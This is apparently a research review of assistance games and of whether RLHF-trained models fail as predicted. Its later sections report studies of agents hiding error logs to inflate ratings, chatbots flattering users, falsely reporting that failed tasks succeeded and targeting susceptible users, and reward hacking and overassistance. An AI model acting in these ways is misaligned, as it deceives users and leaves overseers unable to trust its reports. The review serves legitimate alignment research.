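AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules of the game, which determine the position after each move and who has won. An assistant lacks both kinds of information, since the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero replaces them with learned predictions. Its network takes in the history of play and has four outputs, or heads:

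- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.
- The *reward-parameter head* gives, for every cell of the grid, the probability of each block type in the blueprint.
- The *human-action head* predicts what the human will do next.

The reward-parameter head keeps so many goals manageable by making one small prediction for each of 1,100 cells, so the network doesn't have to list the possible houses. These predictions are enough to calculate the expected reward of any placement because the reward adds up block by block, but few goals outside Minecraft can be divided this way.

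To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations of the game:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations, those the policy head rates highly, and those it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint. It then repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is new to the search.
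4. The value head estimates the reward from there on, and the program uses the total to update its score for every action along the path.

The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it. The simulated human's moves become part of the history that the blueprint predictions depend on, so the search can allow for what the assistant would learn from the human's next move. Methods that learn a reward and then act on it can't plan this way.

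Training alternates between playing many games in parallel and adjusting the network to reduce a loss. For a stretch of $n$ steps, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda_1 D_{KL}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) + \lambda_4 D_{KL}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

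Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed, $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the λs are weights. The first term pulls the policy head towards the choices of the tree search, and the second corrects the value head. The third and fifth penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint and to the human's actual move. The fourth keeps the blueprint predictions close to those the network made during the game. When the team removed this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25 to 18 per cent, because the network overfitted to the latest houses.

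Working with the simulated human that PPO had failed with, AssistanceZero reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158 and built 27 per cent of the house. Together they completed 80 per cent of it, compared with 71 per cent for the human alone. The tree search mattered only during training, since an assistant that acted directly on the policy head's output did just as well. Without memory, the assistant contributed nothing, as one would expect if it has to accumulate evidence about the blueprint.

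### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant that performs well with one simulated human may be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. *Reward-based* models choose actions that build the house efficiently, with some noise added in one case. *Imitation* models predict what a real person would do next. The team trained them on 18 recorded episodes of five people building houses. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The third kind, *piKL*, runs a tree search for reward but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so it favours actions that are both useful and typical of people.

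| Human model | Error in predicting real players working alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 episodes | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all 18 episodes | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is cross-entropy, so lower is better. The reward-based models build much faster than people and predict their actions badly. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it builds more slowly than people do. piKL predicts slightly worse than the imitation model but builds at nearly human speed.

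The team then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward-based human models did worst, and those trained with piKL generally did best. This is a problem for much of the earlier value-learning research, which assumed that people act almost optimally, with random errors, but less of a problem for assistance games themselves, because their definition allows any human model.

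### Tests with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others whose training resembled that of language models. The first learned to predict the human's actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, and it acts only when confident of the human's next move, much like code autocomplete. The second is the same network after further training on recordings of the expert helper. The middle columns of the table show results with the piKL human, and the last column shows real people's average rating of the assistant's helpfulness.

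| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of the three assistants, in varying order. They weren't told which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For instance, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the others, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

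The autocomplete assistant acted only on what was predictable, and it achieved very little in Minecraft. This result is relevant to the *empowerment* approach, because the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also writes only the predictable parts. But programs contain a lot of routine code, so the same strategy may work much better for coding.

The comparison favors AssistanceZero because the fine-tuned assistant had recordings of the expert from only nine episodes, whereas AssistanceZero could play as many simulated games as the team chose to run. The team also did not test an assistant trained with full RLHF, although raters could have compared longer clips of play, as they did for simulated robots in 2017.

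The houses were also small, at most 9 × 8 × 8 blocks. The supply of blocks was unlimited, and the test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses. Participants built houses that the researchers had assigned, following a transparent overlay on the screen. The method finds the best response to a fixed model of the human, so it leaves out the 2016 idea of a person who plans how to teach the machine.

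Even so, the experiment removes the main technical reason for dismissing assistance games. The worst-case intractability results are still true, but they didn't prevent a useful approximate solution. The experiment also casts some doubt on the claim that the idea lost for lack of money. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the game so that a university laboratory could afford to train on it, using a simulator about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. Open Philanthropy's grant to the centre paid for part of the work, so somebody could probably have tried it a few years earlier.

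### What can be proved

AssistanceZero comes with no mathematical guarantees. A year later, another Berkeley team that includes Russell proved some for simpler games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference θ and takes one action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no common language, so they have to develop one while also trying to earn reward.

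With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues still found algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Over many rounds, the algorithms' average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

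The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people won't do. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. The paper proves that if they can respond, there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm can learn. The theory therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want, which was the centre's own worry about recommender systems.

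*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gets an exact solution by restricting the game further, to cases where a single human action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot interprets her moves as though she were working alone, and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, they finish the wrong shape whatever she does. If she puts a block on top, it puts one at the side, and if she puts hers at the side, it puts one on top. A robot that expects her to choose moves for what they communicate avoids this failure whatever it believed at the start.

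That solution can't be extended to the Minecraft game. A single action chosen from 20,000 can distinguish at most 20,000 goals, and the assistant has to collect evidence there over hundreds of steps.

### Simulated users for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose their chat-based assistance game as a replacement for RLHF. The judge in that game has access to the simulated user's task, so an assistant earns little reward by fooling the user into thinking it has succeeded. In a version for programmers, some tests would be hidden from the user as well, so the assistant would gain by looking for bugs she might never notice.

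Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, built something very close to this. One of them, Serina Chang, is on the centre's faculty, and the centre supplied some of the computing power. Their simulated user is given an intent taken from a real conversation, the assistant receives only the messages, and two other models, which are also given the intent, score the conversation. They call this a partial observability problem rather than an assistance game, but it has the same parts.

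They changed only the simulated user. They compared the usual method, instructing a language model to play a user, with fine-tuning the same model on what real users had typed in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Finally, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The first two columns of results show the judges' average scores out of 100, and the last shows how often people preferred the assistant to the original, untrained one.

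| Training partner | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points but made no measurable difference with real people. Suh and colleagues also gave the role-players real opening messages and varied personalities. This helped on a benchmark of real conversations but did not close the gap, and using a stronger model as the role-player made no significant difference. But enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 68 to 75 per cent on the same benchmark.

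These results agree with those from Minecraft, where the best human models also came from recordings of people. They weaken the argument that language models have made human models easy to obtain. A prompt is easy to write, but a good simulated user requires many real conversations, and the companies that run chatbots have far more of those than anyone else. The simulated user may also need updating, because people will talk differently to a better assistant.

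Deng and colleagues, who reward questions for the information they bring in, found that an assistant can exploit an overly obliging simulated user. In early experiments, the simulated customer answered vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to ask vague questions repeatedly, which earned high rewards in training but didn't help in harder situations that called for a precise question. The team replaced the customer with a stricter one that answers a vague question with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the question is specific.

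The assistant had optimised correctly, but its model of people was wrong. A better algorithm would have exploited the obliging customer even sooner, so the accuracy of the human model matters more as algorithms for solving these games improve.

A stricter simulated user can work well, at least for a narrow task. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started from detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a request for an image. An eight-billion-parameter model then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what was asked. The model was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. Training raised this share from 28 to 78 per cent when the model could ask one question per missing detail. Training made almost no difference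 when the model couldn't ask anything, so the model had become better at asking rather than at guessing.

The trained assistant also did better with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce photographs by writing a request and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they wanted. They got somewhat closer to the photograph with the trained assistant and answered 2.81 questions per round on average, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions and the participants' answers were longer, but the rounds were about a minute and a half shorter.

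Their simulated user was also a language model following instructions, the kind that failed in the study by Suh and colleagues. It probably did better here because answering questions about a picture from a written description requires much less invention than making up one side of an open conversation. The simulation was still wrong about when people would stop. To mimic impatience, the team had simulated users give up after a random number of questions, but real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

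### Working out what a question is worth

None of these trained language models has to keep an explicit list of what the user might want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) reintroduced such a list in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They point out that AssistanceZero and other existing solvers can't be applied to goals expressed in ordinary language, which don't divide into cells of a grid. Their method, REVOIR, requires no training.

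They define a *conversational assistance game*, in which a state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. Either player can send messages or act on the world, and θ is a description in words of what the user intends. The shared reward is

$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a),$$

where $G$ is the value of the final result to a user with intent θ, and $C$ is the burden on her of reading questions, writing answers or dealing with a wrong result. In one version the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts. In the other the user can correct the assistant and let it try again, a possibility that earlier research on clarifying questions had mostly ignored.

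At each turn, a language model proposes a handful of intents that the user might have (five in one of the experiments) and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores serve as the belief $b$. REVOIR then estimates the value of acting and of asking by simulating the user's replies:

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R^{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{correction})\big],$$

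$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b'') - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})\big].$$

$R^{\text{act}}$ is the expected reward of the best available action, $b'$ is the belief after a correction, and $b''$ is the belief after an answer. If the user accepts the result or has no chance to correct it, the second part of $V^{\text{act}}$ is zero. REVOIR asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is larger than $V^{\text{act}}$.

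Suppose someone wants a wedding toast but hasn't said whether she is a friend of the bride or the groom, and the assistant is 70 per cent sure that it's the bride. The right toast is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking and getting an answer subtracts 0.1 in total from that value, and so does a correction.

| | Write the toast now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends with the toast | 0.70 | 0.90 |
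| She can correct it | 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 | 0.90 |

The assistant should ask in the first case and simply write the toast in the second, although it is equally uncertain in both.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, REVOIR was more accurate than agents that reasoned step by step before deciding whether to ask. Methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate but needed more questions, 1.3 to 2.8 times as many with one of the models. When users could correct answers, REVOIR relied on the corrections and was the only method to reduce the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning-effort settings, apparently because they spent the extra effort working out the answer instead of checking whether they had understood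 the question.

The second test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen in which an assistant prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences when given examples of other people's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

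REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose main use is to lead to a better one. It also can't freely mix questions with physical actions, so it couldn't make a pie crust while waiting to ask about the filling. The experiments used only simulated users. In 72 of 89 cases checked from the question-answering test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

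A designer can at least read REVOIR's list of possible intents, whereas RLHF provides no such list. But the list is short, and if the user's real intent isn't on it, the assistant may be confidently wrong in the way Carey described. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the language model propose new intents during the conversation.

### Task goals and human values

In an assistance game, θ can be a blueprint, the missing details of a picture or a taste for oat milk. Although the mathematics doesn't distinguish these from everything a person cares about, experiments with them are at best indirect evidence of early progress towards learning human values.

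Each training experiment relied on an answer known in advance. AssistanceZero's loss includes the probability of the true blueprint, which the program can calculate only because it chose the blueprint. Suh and colleagues gave the judges the hidden intent, and Pranav M R and colleagues counted details that they had removed themselves. No dataset pairs people's behaviour with a correct description of their values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can infer such a description from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't determine which actions were mistakes. A designer could ask people to describe their values and train on the descriptions, but the machine would then learn to predict what people say about themselves.

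The goals were also complete and fixed, and participants could look at the blueprint or photograph at any time. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have uncertain or changing preferences and may want the assistant to make some of the decisions. Someone choosing a career or a kitchen often hasn't decided what she wants, and the assistant's questions may influence what she decides.

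A task goal also leaves out most of what matters to a person. In the Minecraft game, the reward depends only on the blocks, so an assistant that infuriated the player while placing them correctly would earn the same reward. This does no harm in a world of 1,100 cells, but an assistant with access to someone's email and bank account has to respect many wishes that no task description mentions. The centre distrusted written objectives because they leave out such wishes.

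The hidden preferences in ADAPT are a little closer to values, because they apply to many meals and the user doesn't list them when she asks for an omelette. But they are all about food and how to serve it, and ADAPT was also where the assistants did poorly. Even with REVOIR, they violated more than 40 per cent of the preferences.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote the REVOIR paper, was also the lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which argues that preferences represent human values poorly. The two positions are compatible if an assistance game describes a job somebody wants done rather than everything she values. On that narrower interpretation, the experiments support the view that the approach was neglected rather than refuted, since assistants trained or designed with it were more useful than several alternatives. But Russell hoped that machines would stay under control because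 they are uncertain about human preferences in general. To test that, researchers would need an assistant that is still uncertain about its user's values after it has worked out the task, and that changes its behaviour as a result.

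## Whether preference-trained models fail as the theory predicted

Nobody has run that test, but the systems that companies did build offer another way to check the centre's theory. Russell and his colleagues predicted that a machine maximising an imperfect stand-in for what people want would go wrong in certain ways, and they proposed the assistance game as a remedy. If models trained with RLHF go wrong in those ways, their account of the problem may be right even though hardly anyone adopted the remedy.

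### What the theory leads one to expect

RLHF uses a reward model fitted to raters' judgements as a stand-in for what is good for the user. An answer can look good to the rater without being good for the user, and where the two differ, training can be expected to favour the answer that pleases the rater. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes suggests that optimising harder for the reward model's score will make this worse.

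The theory also predicts that a model will learn to influence the people who score it, if it can, because changing their judgments is another way to raise its score. Russell made the same argument about algorithms that maximise clicks. The theory predicts, too, that RLHF will produce models that are overconfident about what people want, because it trains them to maximise a single score without treating that score as uncertain.

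Researchers outside the centre had also expected models to please and influence their raters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions earlier work that treats such failures as cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. The theory's prediction that models would be overconfident about what people want is more distinctive, because Goodhart's law does not cover when a machine should ask a question.

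Ethan Perez and others found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. The centre's researchers mostly turned to RLHF in 2023, so the centre can't claim to have forecast all this before anyone saw it in language models.

### Raters who see only part of the work

When an AI agent browses the web or runs software, the person rating it usually sees a summary or a log and misses the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF then teaches. Russell and Dragan were among the authors. Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value a rater would expect after seeing only the visible part. If the agent's behaviour fully determines what the rater sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$.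 The rater can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with one that does what is truly best. $E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates an agent's work, and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. The trained agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its work looks better to her than the best agent's and its $E^+$ is higher on average. It shows *overjustification* if its $E^-$ is lower but its work is actually worse, because it gave up too much quality to make a good impression.

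In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 to the user, and can then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off the error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes having failures hidden from her. When the log contains nothing about the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or failed to install the second package and hid the failure. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases. In the first, the package installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees no message thinks a hidden failure is 50 per cent likely. In the second, it installs one time in ten, and she thinks a hidden failure is 90 per cent likely.

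| Agent's plan | First case: true value | First case: value to the rater | Second case: true value | Second case: value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the package and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the package and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors even though logging them is worth more, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the rater would then suspect it of hiding a failure. It therefore learns to try installing a package that will probably fail, just to show her it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, and it means that telling raters to be more suspicious won't necessarily help.

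Lang and colleagues proved a general version. If a policy looks best to the rater but isn't, and the policy that is best doesn't look best to her, then the policy she prefers must have at least one of the two faults. The theorem is good support for the diagnosis, but it can't establish how often real raters are misled or by how much.

They also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the rater believes, a repair in the spirit of the centre's remedy. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, the repaired version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where the agent hides errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from the ratings what the user thinks of each case separately. The raters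 were simulated, and a designer would have to know what real raters believe. Still, this is one of the few results that favour part of the remedy, because the improvement came entirely from a better model of the human.

### Learning whom to please

A chatbot company can also train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This feedback is free, but it comes from the same people the model is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan, tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a safety-trained model and repeatedly trained it on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of everyday conversation.

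Within a few rounds the model was telling people what they wanted to hear, even when it was bad for them, and reporting that failed tasks had succeeded. In one of the four settings, Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of users so that only 2 per cent rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from the context and treated everyone else properly.

This makes the fault hard to find. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Even two or three would barely change an average score. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

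The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but in one setting the trained model stopped lying about a failed task and instead gently talked users out of wanting it done.

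This fits the centre's expectation about influence more closely than any other evidence here, and Carroll had made the same prediction about recommender systems. But the researchers wrote the susceptible users themselves, so the experiment shows that training will find such people if they exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also concede that a model trained on paid raters has less opportunity to target susceptible people, since it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. They cite a study by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions, as evidence that a weaker version of the effect occurs with real people.

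### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Myra Cheng and colleagues have since compared how AI systems and people give advice about personal conflicts. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they found that the systems endorsed what users had done more often than people did, including when it was unsafe or unethical. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in *Science* in which Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to behave helpfully towards others and more dependent on the AI. If so, sycophantic models change their users, although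 that doesn't mean training rewarded the models for doing so.

The centre's diagnosis is correct only if optimising for ratings causes sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and others found some evidence of this in a large collection of ratings, where people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evaluations record where sycophancy appears without identifying its cause.

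*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) comes closer to isolating a cause. Freedman was a doctoral student at the centre and Papadatos was visiting it. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the poem. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than when the user had expressed no opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often it was more positive when the user liked the poem and how often it was when the user disliked it. If those figures were 80 and 20 per cent, for example, the model's sycophancy would be 60 points.

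They then had the model write up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The gap widened as the number of answers increased. Because both models stayed the same and only the strength of optimisation for the score changed, this is direct evidence for the diagnosis.

Their repair was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations and estimates how sycophantic an answer is. They subtracted this estimate from the reward:

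$$\hat R = R - \lambda S,$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $S$ the sycophancy score and λ the weight of the penalty. When they selected answers by $\hat R$ instead, the gap narrowed as the number of answers rose. CHAI described this as a general method for behaviours that RLHF doesn't discourage enough. It does nothing for the centre's remedy, however, because the result is still a single score to maximise. The method is much like rewriting the vacuum robot's reward after seeing it dump the dirt. Somebody has to notice the fault first and collect examples of it. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle.

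*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the diagnosis is too simple. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families, most of them before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used multiple-choice questions to measure two kinds of sycophancy.

The first test inserted a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model that had only been pretrained gave such claims some weight, and more if they came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger, so this can't be an effect of RLHF.

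In the second test, the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave them up more often. The further-trained models gave up even more when the user named a different answer, abandoning 61 to 100 per cent of the answers they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12 to 52 per cent.

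Giving in to objections does come from later training, but it appeared after the first step, in which a model imitates example answers and there is no reward model to exploit. The next step, training on preferences, reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. These results suggest that much depends on the examples and methods a developer uses, so they support neither the centre's diagnosis nor its remedy. Most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter, so the largest assistants may behave differently.

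Yao and colleagues also found that later training made the models much more confident in their answers but not much more accurate on most of the tests. This differs from the overconfidence the centre expected, which is about what the user wants. These models were overconfident about facts, and they abandoned their answers as soon as somebody objected.

### How far to push an imperfect reward

Sycophancy is one case of *reward hacking*, in which a machine scores well on its reward without doing what the designers wanted. A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards so bad that nobody would expect them to work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from the behaviour the designers had in mind, which they call the *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model that has been trained by imitation but not yet by RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the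 true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than the base policy did.

One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars among human drivers, with average traffic speed as the proxy. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but the trained cars broke that correlation by learning to block the slip roads. Motorway traffic flowed freely, while the drivers stuck behind these cars never got on.

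This suggests letting the machine improve on the base policy but penalising it for straying into situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose the correlation is $r$ and training raises the proxy by $\tilde\Delta$ standard deviations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proved that the change in the true reward, Δ, also in standard deviations, satisfies

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

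χ² measures how far the machine has departed from the base policy. When it is 1, the situations the machine gets into are on average twice as likely as under the base policy, and when it is 4, five times as likely. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the proxy gain no longer guarantees a true gain.

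Developers already use a similar penalty in RLHF. Their penalty uses a different measure, the KL divergence, which grows more slowly as behaviour becomes very unusual, and it compares individual choices rather than the situations they lead to. The table shows the true reward in two of the five test environments, with each penalty set to the best strength found. In the second environment, a program gives insulin to a simulated diabetic, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin.

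| Training | Language model | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| Usual penalty | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | −47.6 |

Without a penalty, both programs did much worse than if nobody had optimised anything, as the centre's diagnosis implies. In the language model, however, the usual penalty already prevented the damage. The new one improved on it by 0.13, which is less than the variation between training runs with the usual penalty. (The "true" reward there was itself only a larger reward model, so this environment is partly artificial.)

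The insulin results matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Each dose can be close to what the base policy would have given while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on individual doses misses this drift. The χ² penalty did much better because it applied to the patient's resulting condition.

The penalty partly resembles the centre's remedy. The penalised program is cautious in unfamiliar situations, like the robot that avoids lava under inverse reward design. But it never asks people for guidance, and it has no estimate of human preferences that a correction could update.

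### Helping before anyone needs help

There is less evidence on the centre's more distinctive prediction, overconfidence about what people want. The best comes from *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), in which language models acted as teachers watching a student work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The student was a smaller language model. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could wait or step in after each piece, but could step in only once.

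A teacher who isn't sure whether the student needs help should usually read on, since she can still step in later. The four models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, instead stepped in on 90 per cent of the problems, after seeing an average of 18 per cent of the student's work. GPT-5.2 stepped in 98 per cent of the time even on problems the student would have got right alone.

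In another condition, the teachers saw the student's whole attempt and were told whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54 per cent of the problems, and on less than 3 per cent of those the student had solved. Evidently they could judge when help was unnecessary if they were given this information, but they didn't wait for it otherwise.

Teo and colleagues also had 50 people teach the same student on 30 of the brain teasers.

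| When the student's work appears bit by bit | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the work seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Help that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

Across all three subjects, the models' help turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5 per cent of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 5.4 per cent. It did not reliably prepare the student for a new problem that needed the same skill.

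This is close to what the centre's theory predicts, because the models acted as though they already knew that the student wanted help and how much. But the results support the centre's description of the fault more than its explanation. Teo and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, and a chatbot may step in simply because nearly all its training examples end with a reply. In a follow-up test, telling the models to intervene only if it was truly necessary made little difference.

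### Repairs without assistance games

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still see no reason to adopt assistance games, because researchers and companies found most of the faults by ordinary testing and have reduced some of them by ordinary means. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. Preference training made the Tülu 3 models less likely to give in. On the questions it was surest about, the finished version of Qwen2.5 resisted a user's wrong suggestion better than the pretrained version.

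Other theories also led people to expect the faults. Lang and colleagues note that a 2017 report described evaluators misjudging the movements of a simulated robot hand. Paul Christiano, who led the original work on RLHF, wrote with others in 2021 that people can't rate an AI system accurately if it knows relevant things they don't. Williams and colleagues list several more accounts of why a system might tamper with its own feedback. If the centre's theory and a rival both make sycophancy 90 per cent likely, observing sycophancy gives no reason to prefer either theory.

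The centre's best answer is that the repairs have been narrow. According to Papadatos and Freedman, an earlier attempt to train sycophancy away reduced it by an average of 20 per cent on one set of questions but did not reduce it on two others. Less agreement is also not always better, since a model should change its mind when the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can damage this ability. Ordinary repairs also depend on somebody noticing the fault, which is hard if a model misbehaves with only 2 per cent of its users.

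That is a good argument for wanting something better than repairs, but it doesn't show that assistance games would be better. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the games remove the incentive to deceive. This is true in Minecraft, where the program has the blueprint, but in their proposal for chatbots a language model would judge the assistant and supply the reward. Its verdict would again be a stand-in for what the user wants, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Williams and colleagues also used language models as judges, which often missed the subtler kinds of manipulation.

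The remedy looks more promising for overconfidence. Assistants trained with Berant and colleagues' reward learned when a question was worth asking. Researchers could try the same with Teo and colleagues' teachers, rewarding them for how well the student does alone on the *next* problem, and see whether the teachers learn to wait.
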